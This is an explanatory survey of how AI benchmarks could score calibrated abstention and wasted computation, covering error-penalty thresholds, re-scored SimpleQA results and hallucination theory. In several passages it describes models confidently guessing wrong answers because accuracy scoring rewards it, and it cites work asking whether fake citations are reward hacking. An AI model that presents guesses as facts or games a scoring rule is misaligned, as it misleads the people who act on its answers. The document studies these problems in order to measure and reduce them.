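# Evaluating AI systems for calibrated abstention and efficient use of computation

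## What these tests measure

Tests of calibrated abstention and efficient computation measure whether an AI system declines to answer when it is likely to be wrong, and whether it uses computation that does not improve the result. Few AI benchmarks score either. Most are capability tests that count the tasks a system gets right, with no penalty for wrong answers or for the computation used.

Accuracy doesn't measure how often a model declines to answer instead of guessing wrong, or how much computation it uses. In a hypothetical test of 100 questions, two models each get 60 right. Model A guesses at the other 40 and gets them all wrong, while Model B declines 30 and gets 10 wrong. Model A generates 500 tokens (words or pieces of words) per question, and Model B generates 5,000.

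| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 60 | 60 |
| Wrong | 40 | 10 |
| Declined | 0 | 30 |
| Share of questions answered | 100% | 70% |
| Share of answers that are right | 60% | 86% |
| Tokens for the whole test | 50,000 | 500,000 |
| Tokens per right answer | 833 | 8,333 |

Model A and Model B both score 60% on a capability test. Someone who acts on the answers without checking them would much prefer Model B, because only one in seven of its answers is wrong, compared with two in five of Model A's, but someone paying for the tokens might well prefer Model A.

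Model B abstains on those 30 questions. Abstention means declining to give a definite answer because it may well be wrong or because the question has none. Coverage is the share of questions that a system answers. Low coverage is not good in itself. If Model A declined 30 questions at random, it would lose about 18 right answers along with 12 wrong ones. To choose well which questions to decline, a model needs to estimate how likely it is to be right. It is calibrated if its confidence matches its results, so that about 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right. A calibrated model can still be less accurate than an uncalibrated one. Ravikumar (2026), in *The Missing "I Don't Know"*, contrasts an uncalibrated model that is right 70% of the time but always 95% confident with a calibrated one that is right half the time and 50% confident.

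### Why each token costs something

*From Tokens to Watt-hours* (Vartziotis, Kosteli and colleagues, 2026) estimates a language model's energy use by splitting its work into two phases. The model first processes the whole prompt. It then generates its output one token at a time, and each new token takes another round of computation that draws on all the text so far. Most of a reasoning model's extra tokens come from the intermediate work it writes before its final answer. According to OpenAI's developer guide, this reasoning can take anywhere from a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens. Customers do not see the reasoning but pay for it at the output rate, so "output tokens" covers both the reasoning and the final answer.

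Generating more tokens also takes longer, because they come one after another, and uses more electricity. *Towards Green AI* (2026), one of the few works to plot energy use token by token, found that on coding tasks each new token tends to take more energy than the one before. *Energy use of AI inference, efficiency pathways, and test-time scaling* (Oviedo, Kazhamiaka and colleagues) estimates a median of 0.31 watt-hours per query for large models run efficiently at scale, and more than ten times as much for long reasoning queries and those in which a model works through a task in many steps. By its estimate, total energy use can more than double if a tenth of daily requests are long ones. For example, if an ordinary query uses one unit of energy and a long one uses twelve, a hundred queries that include ten long ones use 210 units instead of 100.

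Providers let customers influence how long a model reasons through an effort setting, with levels such as low, high and max. These levels do not correspond to fixed amounts of computation. Anthropic's documentation page for Claude, *Effort*, describes the setting as a behavioural signal, not a strict token budget, and warns that the same level produces different amounts of thinking on Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5. *PetriBench* (2026), a test of reasoning about systems whose state changes, found that similarly named settings often stood for substantially different token budgets in different model families. Two models compared "at high effort" may therefore have used very different amounts of computation.

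### What counts as abstention

Researchers often use "abstention" more broadly. *Know Your Limits*, a survey by Wen, Yao and colleagues (2024), counts any refusal to answer and groups the reasons under the question (it is ambiguous, or nobody could know the answer), the model's knowledge, and human values such as safety and privacy. In *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026) built pairs of prompts that isolate each reason. A question about the release date of the film *Casino Royale* is ambiguous, and adding the year 2006 makes it clear. A question about who wrote *Pride and Prejudice* has an answer, but there is nothing for the model to know about who wrote *Starlight Reverie*, an invented novel. For human values, a harmless request for a tutorial on planning the week's meals is paired with a request for one on picking a front-door lock.

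A request for instructions on picking a lock belongs in a different kind of test. A model that refuses may be able to give correct instructions, so the refusal is no evidence that it can detect the limits of its knowledge. Ravikumar would therefore leave safety refusals to safety benchmarks. An abstention test that includes harmful requests will count cautious refusals as evidence of this ability and reward them.

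It is less clear whether the two behaviours are also separate inside a model. *AbstentionOPSD* (2026) compared the changes that different kinds of training would make to the weights of Qwen3-4B, a small open model. The changes from training for abstention and training for safety refusal were nearly unrelated, scoring −0.03 on a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. But Itai and colleagues altered the same model's internal activity while it ran, and found that pushing it towards one kind of abstention also affected the others. The two results need not conflict, since the first concerns training and the second concerns a model in use. Given both, though, it is unsafe to assume that stricter safety training leaves abstention unchanged.

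*What Is a Clarification?* (2026) treats answering, clarifying and abstaining as separate actions, and one of its prompts tells the model to choose among them according to what it can reliably answer. If plausible readings of the question lead to different answers that the model can give, it should ask which reading the user meant. If it can give only one distinct answer, it should give it, and if it can't answer under any reading, it should abstain. For example, when asked when *Casino Royale* came out, a model that can reliably date two films of that name should ask which one the user meant, a model that can date only one should give that date, and a model that can date neither should abstain. The right reply can therefore differ between models, which makes such questions awkward to mark with a fixed answer key.

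Hedged answers cause the most trouble in practice because graders disagree about how to classify them. *TRAPSBench* (2026), which asks physics questions about videos, instructs its grader to count a reply that expresses doubt but still commits to "left" as an answer. The grader's instructions in *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) count a reply as a non-abstention if it answers without uncertainty or caveats, so the same hedged "left" could well pass as an abstention. If Model A put "I'm not certain, but" in front of 20 of its 40 wrong guesses, its coverage would stay at 100% under the *TRAPSBench* rule but drop to 80% under the looser one. Model A would then look more careful even though it withheld no answers. The stricter rule fits the definition of abstention better, since a definite answer with a caveat is still a definite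 answer. Metric names add to the confusion, as when *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025), a factuality benchmark, uses "hedging rate" for the share of questions that a model did not attempt.

### Three forms of repeated computation

Model B's waste is the computation it could drop while still getting the same questions right and declining the same ones. Some of its 5,000 tokens per question may be useful even though Model A used only 500, because extra computation often improves results. Accuracy on *PetriBench* rose with reasoning effort, though the gains shrank at the highest levels. Anthropic says that moving Claude Fable 5.2 from its second-highest setting to max often brings only a small gain. Waste can arise in three largely unrelated ways.

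One form of redundant reasoning is repetition within a single answer. For example, a model might reach its result after 500 tokens, then work it out again by the same route, doubt it, restate it and use another 4,500 tokens before stopping. The extra reasoning is redundant if removing it would change neither the answer nor its reliability. Reliability matters because a second look sometimes catches a mistake. A lower effort setting can also remove useful work, since according to Anthropic what it cuts includes planning, exploring options, and re-reading and verifying work.

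Another is repeated sampling, which means putting the same question to a model several times and then selecting or combining the answers. Ten attempts of 500 tokens each also come to 5,000. *Beyond Test-Time Compute Strategies* (2026) studies majority voting, a common version in which the most frequent answer wins. Even when no attempt contains padding, most of them can be unnecessary, as when the first three agree and the other seven don't change the result.

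The remaining form of wasted computation is solving the same task again. If a user asks the same question on ten different days, a system that keeps nothing uses 500 tokens each time. Reusing earlier work when the same or a similar task comes up would save most of that. Some models now do a limited version of this within one conversation. OpenAI's older models dropped their reasoning from earlier turns by default, while the GPT-5.6 models keep what is available. OpenAI's guide gives the example of a user who asks for the likely bug in a program and then asks for a fix. A model without its earlier reasoning may have to work out again why the bug occurs. The reasoning doesn't carry over between model families, and keeping it continues a train of thought but doesn't build a store of solved problems.

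Redundant reasoning, repeated sampling and repeated solving can all produce the same token count, so the count alone does not reveal which one occurred. No single test design detects all three. Testers can identify redundant reasoning by reading the text of an answer, where that text is available. They can detect repeated sampling only if they count every attempt and not just the one submitted. They cannot detect repeated solving with a benchmark of 100 unrelated questions, each put once to a system with no memory of the others.

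### Where the ideas come from

Research on machines that decline to answer, which pattern recognition researchers call the reject option, predates language models by half a century. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2019), in *SelectiveNet*, trace it to work by C. K. Chow in 1957. The standard reference is Chow (1970), *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, which gives an optimal rule for rejection and describes how rejecting more cases can lower a system's error rate. In modern terms, the rule is to decline whenever the probability of being right falls below a threshold that depends on how bad errors and rejections are. Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, distinguish two reasons for rejecting an input, ambiguity, where the model cannot recover the right relation between the input and the answer, and novelty, where the input is too unlike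 the training data.

Neural network researchers took up the same idea under the name selective prediction. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) pairs a classifier with a second function that decides, for each input, whether to release the prediction or return "don't know". The paper defines coverage as the probability that an input gets an answer, and it measures error only on the answered inputs. One of its networks sorted small photographs into ten classes with about 6.5% error. When allowed to decline, the network answered 79% of the images, with 0.9% error on those. This tradeoff between coverage and accuracy is still the basis of any abstention test.

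Language models raised the possibility that a system might report its own chances of being right. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) had models propose an answer and then state the probability that it was correct. They also trained models to predict, from the question alone, whether they would get it right. Both methods partly worked. Models trained to predict their success on trivia could also predict, to some degree, which mathematics and coding questions they would get right, but the probabilities they gave for those questions were badly calibrated. The researchers recognized that a model might be learning how hard questions are in general rather than anything about itself. They compared two models of similar ability with different training data, and each predicted its own results somewhat better than the other's, so some self-knowledge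 was probably involved. These results are dated, since the largest model had 52 billion parameters and none was a reasoning model of the present kind.

### What "apart from capability" can mean

In its modest sense, the phrase means reporting a separate score. A tester can easily publish coverage, the number of wrong answers and the number of tokens used next to the 60%, and these figures show how Models A and B differ.

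In the demanding sense, a score must not depend on how much the system knows, and the figures in the table do not meet that standard. Suppose two models with perfect judgement take a 100-question test, answering everything they know and declining the rest. If one knows 90 of the answers and the other 30, their coverage is 90% and 30%. Counting wrong answers favours models that know more, because a model that knows 95 answers can give at most five wrong ones, however recklessly it guesses. A fairer method is to look only at the questions each model did not answer correctly, of which Model A declined none and Model B three-quarters. But these questions will tend to be harder for a strong model than for a weak one, because the strong model gets the easier ones right, so the two models are compared on different questions.

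Calibration looks like a better candidate, because a model with low accuracy can still give accurate estimates of its confidence. The early evidence is mixed. Kadavath and colleagues found no noticeable correlation between accuracy and calibration across the tasks in BIG-Bench, a large and varied collection. But they also found that larger models were better calibrated than smaller ones, which is more relevant to leaderboards because they compare models. Ravikumar points out that a model can look better calibrated simply by answering only when its confidence is high, so calibration on the answers given is strictly comparable only between models that answer the same share of questions. Ravikumar also considers it an open problem to write questions beyond a given model's ability, since those questions differ from one model to the next.

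*AbstentionOPSD* found that the training change for abstention was almost unrelated to the one for solving problems, at 0.05 on the same scale as before. It is therefore plausible that training could improve one behaviour without much disturbing the other, at least in a model of that size. The result does not provide a score that is independent of knowledge.

Tests of efficient computation have the same problem. A model that remembers a formula writes two lines where another has to derive it in forty, and its answer is shorter because it knows more, not because it wastes less. To measure waste alone, a tester would have to find by experiment the fewest tokens each model needs to answer equally well, then compare that number with the tokens the model used.

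## Why measure them apart from capability, and why not

The main argument for scoring abstention separately is that accuracy alone rewards guessing. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) traces hallucinations, which are confident and plausible falsehoods, to the way models first learn from text. It attributes their persistence, after years of work on the problem, to the way benchmarks score answers.

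### Accuracy rewards guessing

Suppose that a right answer earns one point and anything else earns nothing. A model with probability p of being right scores p points on average if it answers and zero if it abstains, so guessing never scores worse than abstaining and scores better on average whenever p is above zero. OpenAI's web article *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) gives the example of guessing a person's birthday. A random date has a 1 in 365 chance of being right, while "I don't know" has none. Over 10,000 such questions, a model that always guesses would average about 27 right answers and 9,973 wrong ones, and its accuracy score would treat the wrong answers the same as abstentions.

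Kalai and colleagues give a short proof. If the list of possible answers is finite and one of them is right, then whatever the model believes, at least one answer must have some chance of being right, so giving that answer has a higher expected score than declining.

A few lucky guesses are enough to change a ranking. Models A and B each got 60 of 100 questions right, but if 3 of Model A's 40 guesses had happened to be right, it would lead by 63 to 60 with 37 wrong answers against Model B's 10. Something similar happened with two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, when Kalai and colleagues ran both:

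| | o4-mini | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 20.6% | 16.0% |
| Wrong | 76.8% | 20.8% |
| Declined | 2.6% | 63.2% |
| Share of answers that are right | 21% | 43% |

o4-mini was more accurate than GPT-5-mini, but it also gave nearly four times as many wrong answers. OpenAI had published a similar comparison in September 2025, in which o4-mini had 24% accuracy and a 75% error rate, while GPT-5-mini had 22% accuracy and a 26% error rate. The lower accuracy doesn't mean that GPT-5-mini knew less, because it scored slightly higher than o4-mini (21.8% to 20.2%) when the prompt told both models to make their best guess.

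Kalai and colleagues say that developers in effect optimize benchmark scores throughout development, including when they choose data, architectures and algorithms, and that this favours models that guess. Guessing does raise expected scores on accuracy benchmarks, but the paper's evidence that developers optimize for those scores is indirect: Google and OpenAI publish accuracy benchmark results for their models. The SimpleQA comparison counts somewhat against the claim, since OpenAI released GPT-5-mini, the newer model, despite its lower accuracy.

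The evidence about rewards used in training is more direct. Ravikumar cites an experiment in which Yin and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and rewarded only answers that matched the correct number. The models became more likely to call tools they did not have, although the training involved no tools. Ravikumar interprets this as a sign that they had learned always to produce an answer. Models could well learn the same habit from a benchmark that is also used for training. A benchmark used only to compare finished models has a weaker influence, which depends on how much developers care about the ranking.

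### The benchmark survey

To find out how common this kind of scoring is, Kalai and colleagues examined four popular leaderboards in June 2025. Two of them, HELM Capabilities and the Open LLM Leaderboard, combine existing benchmarks, and the other two belong to single benchmarks, SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam. After removing duplicates, they had ten benchmarks:

| What earns credit | Benchmarks | Credit for "I don't know" |
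|---|---|---|
| The right option or an exact match | MMLU-Pro, GPQA, MuSR, BIG-Bench Hard | None |
| An answer equivalent to the reference answer | Omni-MATH, MATH (hardest level) | None |
| Either of the above, depending on the question | Humanity's Last Exam | None |
| Text that follows the instructions | IFEval | None |
| A software patch that passes its tests | SWE-bench | None |
| A high mark on a ten-point scale | WildBench | Partial |

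Even WildBench, which uses a language model to grade replies to real users, may favour guessing. Its instructions give 3 or 4 points to a reply that does not meaningfully help the user, and 5 or 6 to a fair reply that contains factual errors or hallucinations. An honest "I don't know" could therefore score lower than a reply with false claims. Model graders also sometimes mark long wrong answers as correct, even in mathematics.

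The survey is small and describes mid-2025. The Open LLM Leaderboard stopped updating that year, and the full HELM collection is much larger than its main leaderboard and includes some questions to which "I don't know" is the right answer. Among newer tests, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025), which tests factual knowledge, subtracts a point for every wrong answer. But Kalai and colleagues doubt that a few such tests can outweigh the many that reward guessing, so they want to change how the popular benchmarks are scored. In their own trial, making a model abstain when two of its answers disagreed lowered the accuracy of all four leading models tested, but raised their scores once the prompt stated how errors would count.

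Giving models a search engine would raise accuracy but would not remove the incentive to guess. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025, preprint) points out that right-or-wrong grading still rewards a guess whenever the search fails to produce a confident answer.

### Facts that appear only once

The falsehoods begin in pretraining, when a model learns to predict the next word of a text. Kalai and colleagues prove that this produces errors even if everything in the text is true. Their proof uses the model as a classifier, which labels a statement valid if the model gives it a probability above a certain threshold. The classifier is applied to an even mix of true statements from the training text and randomly chosen false ones. The rate at which the model generates errors must be at least about twice the rate at which the classifier mislabels these statements.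 If a person's birthday never appears in the text, no classifier can distinguish the true date from the 364 false ones, so a model that has learned to state birthdays will state false ones too.

For arbitrary facts like these, which follow no pattern, the paper derives a more specific bound. With probability of at least 99%,

error rate ≥ s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here N is the number of training examples, s is the share of them that state a fact found nowhere else in the data, and E is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to any question, which is 364 for birthdays. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration in the probabilities that the model assigns to pieces of text, not in the confidence it states to a user.

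If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training data, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The argument builds on Alan Turing's method for estimating how much a sample has missed. If 200 of 1,000 birthday notices are about people no other notice mentions, about 20% of further notices will probably be about people who aren't in the sample. A model that has learned to state birthdays as readily as the notices do will also state birthdays for these people, and almost all of them will be wrong.

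The round figure of 20% holds only for very large data sets. With δ at zero, the bound is 18% for 100 million training examples and less than 8% for one million. It also does not cover facts that appear many times, such as the capitals of countries, which models rarely get wrong. References to books and articles also tend to appear repeatedly, but models have often invented them. Kalai and colleagues suggest that such errors come from a poor fit between the model and the facts, which the bound does not cover.

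The bound also does not make hallucination inevitable in a finished product. Pretraining tends to keep δ small, but later training can teach a model to decline, which raises δ and loosens the bound. A model that declined every question would make no errors. The bound does show that cleaner data alone won't remove hallucination, so a model has to learn when to decline.

Some researchers reject the emphasis on incentives. *Incentives or Ontology?* (2025) argues that hallucination comes from the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, and that only an external system for checking truth can eliminate it. It reports that a model kept hallucinating after the incentives were removed. This result is compatible with the bound, which predicts errors from pretraining, before benchmarks have any influence. The drop from 77% to 21% wrong answers between two OpenAI models suggests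 that developers can reduce errors considerably without replacing the architecture.

*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) makes the narrower criticism that Kalai and colleagues name two causes of false answers without separating them by experiment. A model may be unable to retrieve the fact, or training may have rewarded it for not abstaining. To separate these causes, the study compares questions about obscure but real items with questions that have no answer. The model is about equally unable to answer either kind, but the honest reply differs. Until experiments like this settle how much each cause contributes, nobody can say how far new scoring rules would reduce hallucination. This uncertainty does less to weaken the case for measuring hallucination separately from capability, because wrong answers do the same damage whatever causes them.

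### Accuracy gives computation no weight

A similar argument applies to computation, because accuracy doesn't measure how many tokens a model uses. *OckBench* (Du, Kang et al., 2025) reports accuracy of 84.5% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 83.0% for Claude Opus 4.7. Ranking the models by accuracy would put Opus 4.6 first, even though it used nearly four times as many tokens.

Using more tokens without changing any answers leaves a model's accuracy the same, but any additional correct answer raises it, however many tokens that takes. Suppose Model B's developer could raise its score from 60 to 61 by doubling the tokens the model uses on the whole test, from 500,000 to a million. The model would move up the ranking, even though the extra half a million tokens produced only one more correct answer.

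The incentive to waste computation is probably weaker than the incentive to guess, because customers pay for tokens and wait for them. They therefore have some reason to prefer a model that uses fewer, even if no benchmark measures efficiency. They get no comparable signal when a confident answer is a guess. But a customer's bill doesn't show how much of the computation was unnecessary, so separate tests are still needed to measure that.

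### What capability tests are good for

A capability test shows what a system can do at its limit, which matters most for some purposes. A research group with a hard problem wants to know whether a system can solve it at all. Someone assessing danger wants to know whether an attacker could ever get the system to succeed. Suppose each attempt at breaking into a computer has a 5% chance of working. A test that adds a point for success and subtracts one for failure would give the system −0.9 per attempt on average, well below the 0 for a system that never tries. Yet an attacker who can make 100 independent attempts has a better than 99% chance of succeeding at least once.

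Error penalties are therefore wrong for a test of dangerous capabilities, and an abstention score should be reported alongside a capability score rather than replace it. The cost of success should still be reported, since far more people can afford an attack that takes $10 of computation than one that takes $10 million. Accuracy is also an imperfect measure of a system's limit when models differ in their willingness to guess. GPT-5-mini got 16.0% on SimpleQA by default and 21.8% when told to guess, so a tester who wants to know the most a system can do should tell it to answer every question.

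Guessing also does little harm when someone can easily check the answer. Artificial Analysis, whose own test penalizes errors, accepts that attempts that might fail are useful in some settings, such as coding new features, but holds that a model should never make up facts. Suppose a right answer is worth 50 times the effort of checking it, and a wrong one does no other harm. An attempt is then worthwhile whenever it has more than a 2% chance of success. Checking is especially reliable for formal proofs, because a program such as Lean verifies every step.

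This is a strong reason not to penalize wrong attempts in every test, but it applies to fewer cases than it may seem to, because a benchmark often has a check that the user lacks. SWE-bench runs prepared tests on each patch, while a programmer who asks a model to fix a fault may have no test that would expose a bad repair. For that programmer, "I couldn't find the cause" is much more useful than a patch that only looks right, but SWE-bench scores them equally. When answers are easy to check reliably, there is much less reason to measure abstention, but failed attempts still use computation, so there is still reason to measure waste.

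Using a very large amount of computation can be worthwhile too. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that its agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which is whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. It is one of seven mathematical problems that each carry a $1 million prize. Live Science's *'Why would you ruin your career?'* reported that the work involved about 10,000 agents and lasted 88 hours. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the agents used about 130 billion output tokens, and another model then took 17 hours to translate the proof into Lean and verify it.

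OpenAI estimates that a similar effort would have cost a customer $15 million, according to Live Science. That figure seems to include its attempts at other problems, because the programmer Simon Willison gets the same amount by multiplying all 300 billion tokens the agents used by the public price of GPT-6 Astra. At that price, the Navier–Stokes work alone would cost about $6.5 million. Both figures are several times the prize, but few people would call the money wasted, because the problem had been open for about 90 years.

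Using a lot of computation is not in itself wasteful, though a test that only penalized token use would give this effort a very low score, because it took 130 billion tokens to produce one right answer. OpenAI had different groups of agents look for a proof and for a disproof and encouraged them to try a variety of approaches. Much of that work presumably led nowhere, but nobody could have known beforehand which part to leave out. To measure waste, a tester would have to repeat the effort with fewer agents or less time and see whether it still succeeded. That is impractical for a problem of this size but possible for ordinary questions. An efficiency test should therefore use tasks that the tester can repeat with several different limits on computation, and leave efforts like this one to capability tests.

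### Whether training makes reform unnecessary

Laboratories have already improved abstention through training under the present scoring, which makes changing the benchmarks look optional. Ravikumar, who wants benchmarks to reward abstention, considers this the strongest objection and accepts that training has measurably improved the models of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. For example, abstention on SimpleQA rose from 2.6% to 63.2% between OpenAI's two small models.

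Ravikumar replies that the improvement is partial and that other kinds of training can undo it. The main evidence comes from AbstentionBench, a collection of 20 data sets on which Kirichenko and colleagues found that training for reasoning made abstention 24% worse on average. This result comes from only two pairs of models, so it shows that reasoning training can harm abstention but not that it generally does. Ravikumar also conjectures that training helps mainly on questions where a model has low confidence and does not help where it is confident but wrong, a claim that still needs testing.

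Ravikumar would consider reform useful but no longer necessary if training alone, with no change to scoring, brought the remaining error below 10% on a benchmark of calibrated abstention. The benchmark would have to report separately on questions that nobody could answer in the given situation, such as a request for the current time from a model that has no clock. This condition is good because it is definite, but it doesn't quite test the conjecture, as Ravikumar admits. A model may learn to recognize that it has no clock and still give confident, wrong answers to other factual questions.

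The progress so far makes it hard to defend the strong claim that separate measurement is necessary, but it doesn't make separate measurement any less useful. OpenAI could only show that GPT-5-mini had improved by reporting wrong answers and abstentions separately, because its accuracy was lower than the older model's.

### The consistent reasoning paradox

Ravikumar's case also draws on a theorem about systems that always answer, which Bastounis, Campodonico and colleagues proved in *On the consistent reasoning paradox of intelligence and optimal trust in AI* (2024). They say a system reasons consistently if it answers a problem correctly no matter which sentence describes it. In one of their examples, a patient needs a total dose of 1 from two treatments that deliver it at different rates, and the system must choose how long to give each to minimize the total time. With rates of 1/10 and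 1/2 per second, the patient should get only the faster treatment, for two seconds. A sentence may state a rate as "1/10" or describe it by a computer program that calculates it to any desired precision.

If each problem comes in only one fixed wording, some system can answer them all correctly. But a system that accepts every equivalent wording and always answers will be wrong infinitely often, however much time and memory it has. Roughly, these errors occur when the two rates are extremely close. The system must eventually stop calculating digits and choose, and someone who knows its code can write a program for the rates whose later digits make the other treatment faster. No separate checker can reliably catch all of these errors either.

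Allowing the system to answer "I don't know" avoids this difficulty. Bastounis and colleagues prove that, for the same problems, there is a system that takes a question and a time limit and, within that limit, either gives a correct answer with a proof or gives up. With a long enough limit, it answers every question that has a single solution. It needs the limit because no program can determine for every question whether it has a single solution. Abstention therefore depends on computation, since the system may decline a question after one minute that it would answer after ten.

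The theorem concerns systems that accept questions of any length and always answer, so it does not apply directly to current models, which have a maximum input length and can decline to answer. Ravikumar does not claim that current models reason consistently in the required sense. Bastounis and colleagues defend unlimited length as a requirement for human-level AI because a person with a scrollbar could find the last digit of a string of any length. Still, the failures they can construct may be unlikely to arise in practice. Each needs a question about as long as the system's own program, plus at most a few thousand characters. If the program includes the model's weights, the question for a model with 52 billion parameters stored at two bytes each would be more than 100 billion characters long. Bastounis and colleagues answer that only the part of the program that handles arithmetic counts,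 which would make the questions much shorter, but it is not obvious how to isolate such a part in a neural network.

The theorem also sets a stricter standard than calibration. Bastounis and colleagues define a trustworthy system as one that is never wrong, so a model that answers only when it is 99% sure, and is right 99% of the time, would not qualify. Ravikumar accepts that practical abstention methods do not meet this standard and treats the theorem as a description of what an ideal system would need. So for current models, the claim that reform is necessary depends on the untested conjecture about training.

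## Scoring right, wrong and withheld answers

Accuracy gives a wrong answer and an abstention the same zero. The simplest repair is to charge for the wrong answer. Suppose that a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses L points and an abstention earns 0, where L is the error penalty. A model with probability p of being right then has an expected score from answering of

p − L(1 − p)

Answering pays when this is above zero. Rearranged, the condition is

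p > L/(1 + L)

The right-hand side is the answering threshold, t. At L = 1 a model should answer only if it is more likely to be right than wrong, and at L = 9 only if it is more than 90% sure. Models A and B both got 60 of 100 questions right, but Model A got 40 wrong and Model B got 10 wrong, so they separate quickly as the penalty rises:

| Error penalty (L) | Answering threshold (t) | Model A | Model B | Always abstain |
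|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 60 | 60 | 0 |
| 1 | 50% | 20 | 50 | 0 |
| 3 | 75% | −60 | 30 | 0 |
| 9 | 90% | −300 | −30 | 0 |

The last column is the always-abstain baseline, the score a system would get by declining every question. A model beats it exactly when the share of its answers that are right exceeds t. Model A's share is 60%, so it falls below the baseline once L passes 1.5, the ratio of its right answers to its wrong ones. Model B falls below it once L passes 6. At L = 9, where one error cancels nine right answers, a user would do better to consult neither model.

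### Any three rewards reduce to one threshold

A test designer might prefer other numbers, such as 4 points for a right answer, 1 for abstaining and 0 for a wrong one. Ravikumar shows that this freedom is smaller than it looks. Call the three rewards r, a and w. Answering pays when pr + (1 − p)w is greater than a, which gives

t = (a − w)/(r − w)

For rewards of 4, 1 and 0, the threshold is 25%. Subtracting 1 from each reward and dividing by 3 gives 1, 0 and −1/3 without changing the order of the models, so the two schemes are the same test with L = 1/3. (On multiple-choice questions with four options, this penalty exactly cancels the expected gain from blind guessing.) The reduction works whenever an abstention earns less than a right answer and at least as much as a wrong one. The rule is Chow's, from 1970, and Ravikumar claims only that applying it to leaderboards that have given no credit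 for abstaining is new.

So the designer's only choice is how bad a wrong answer is compared with a withheld one, and mathematics can't settle that. A wrong answer does much more harm in medicine or law than in creative writing. Ravikumar therefore proposes publishing the ranking over a range of thresholds, so that each reader can pick the one that fits the harm an error would do in their own case. Every sensible set of rewards reduces to a single threshold, so a range from zero to just under 100% covers all of them.

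The ranking of models can change as L increases. Suppose a Model C answers all 100 questions and gets 80 right. It beats Model B by 60 to 50 at L = 1, ties with it at L = 2, and loses by 20 to 30 at L = 3. A leaderboard that reported only L = 1 would rank Model C above Model B, even though Model B is better for anyone whose L is above 2.

However, re-scoring does not change the model's answers. A model might have declined more questions if the prompt had stated the higher penalty, and calculating a range of scores afterwards cannot show whether it would have.

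Mistakes in the answer key also lower scores more when wrong answers are penalized, so a test with a high penalty needs a much more reliable key than an accuracy test does. Ravikumar cites work by Gema and colleagues, who found errors in about 6.5% of the questions they checked in MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test. If every such error caused a right answer to be marked wrong, a model that answered every question correctly would score 93.5 out of 100 at L = 0, but only 87 at L = 1 and 35 at L = 9.

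All of this assumes that an answer is plainly right, wrong or withheld, which is why Ravikumar limits the proposal to questions with short answers. A ten-page legal memo can be mostly right and contain one invented case. Harvey LAB-AA, a test of legal work run by Artificial Analysis, gives no credit for a document with a material hallucination, even if it meets every other criterion. The flawed memo then scores the same as no memo, so L is zero for the task as a whole and a model gains nothing by declining.

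### The 2024 SimpleQA results, re-scored

To see how much the penalty matters in practice, Ravikumar recalculated published SimpleQA results from 2024 at L = 1 and L = 2. The models are long out of date, so the table illustrates the arithmetic but does not show how current systems perform.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined | Score at L = 1 (rank) | Score at L = 2 (rank) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
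| o1-preview | 42.7% | 48.1% | 9.2% | −5.4 (1) | −53.5 (5) |
| GPT-4o | 38.2% | 60.8% | 1.0% | −22.6 (6) | −83.4 (6) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 28.9% | 36.1% | 35.0% | −7.2 (2) | −43.3 (3) |
| Claude 3 Opus | 23.5% | 36.9% | 39.6% | −13.4 (3) | −50.3 (4) |
| GPT-4o mini | 8.6% | 90.5% | 0.9% | −81.9 (8) | −172.4 (8) |
| o1-mini | 8.1% | 63.4% | 28.5% | −55.3 (7) | −118.7 (7) |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 5.7% | 19.3% | 75.0% | −13.6 (4) | −32.9 (1) |
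| Claude 3 Haiku | 5.1% | 19.6% | 75.3% | −14.5 (5) | −34.1 (2) |
| Always abstain | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0 | 0 |

GPT-4o had the second-highest accuracy but ranks sixth at L = 1 because it attempted nearly every question and got most of them wrong. It ranks below Claude 3 Haiku, which gave far fewer correct answers but attempted only a quarter of the questions. The models ranked third to fifth at L = 1 are within 1.1 points of each other, which Ravikumar treats as a tie. At L = 2, the two models that declined three-quarters of the questions rank first and second.

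Always abstaining scores higher than all eight models at both penalties. Even o1-preview was right in only 47% of the answers it gave, short of the 50% it needed at L = 1. If the threshold were 38%, four of the eight models would score higher than always abstaining.

Whether a model scores above zero depends on how hard the questions are, so a negative score does not show that these models were worse than useless. If the test had also included an equal number of questions that every model answered correctly, GPT-4o's score at L = 1 would rise from −22.6 to +38.7, and all eight models would score above the baseline, in the same order as before. Comparing a model with always abstaining is therefore informative only if the questions resemble the ones a user would ask, while a comparison between models is less sensitive to this.

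The L = 2 column also has an odd winner, Claude 3 Sonnet, which got 6% of the questions right. Every model scores below zero in that column, so the one that loses the fewest points overall ranks first. Ravikumar accepts that when a system that never answers tops a leaderboard, the ranking is a correct guide to which system to consult but not a useful measure of capability. This is another reason to publish results for a range of thresholds and to print each model's abstention rate beside its score.

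A smaller problem with the "Declined" column is that a grader had to decide which of the models' free-text replies counted as abstentions. Ravikumar would rather have models choose abstention as a distinct action. Artificial Analysis's multiple-choice version of Humanity's Last Exam allows this by including an option to decline. A benchmark that requires a distinct action should also supply a prompt that explains it. Otherwise, companies that can retrain their models for the format will have an advantage over open models that testers run as they are.

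### How AA-Omniscience works

The most prominent test that now penalizes wrong answers is AA-Omniscience, which the testing firm Artificial Analysis launched in November 2025. The original version had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and science, engineering and mathematics. Artificial Analysis chose these fields partly because they account for 44% of US wages.

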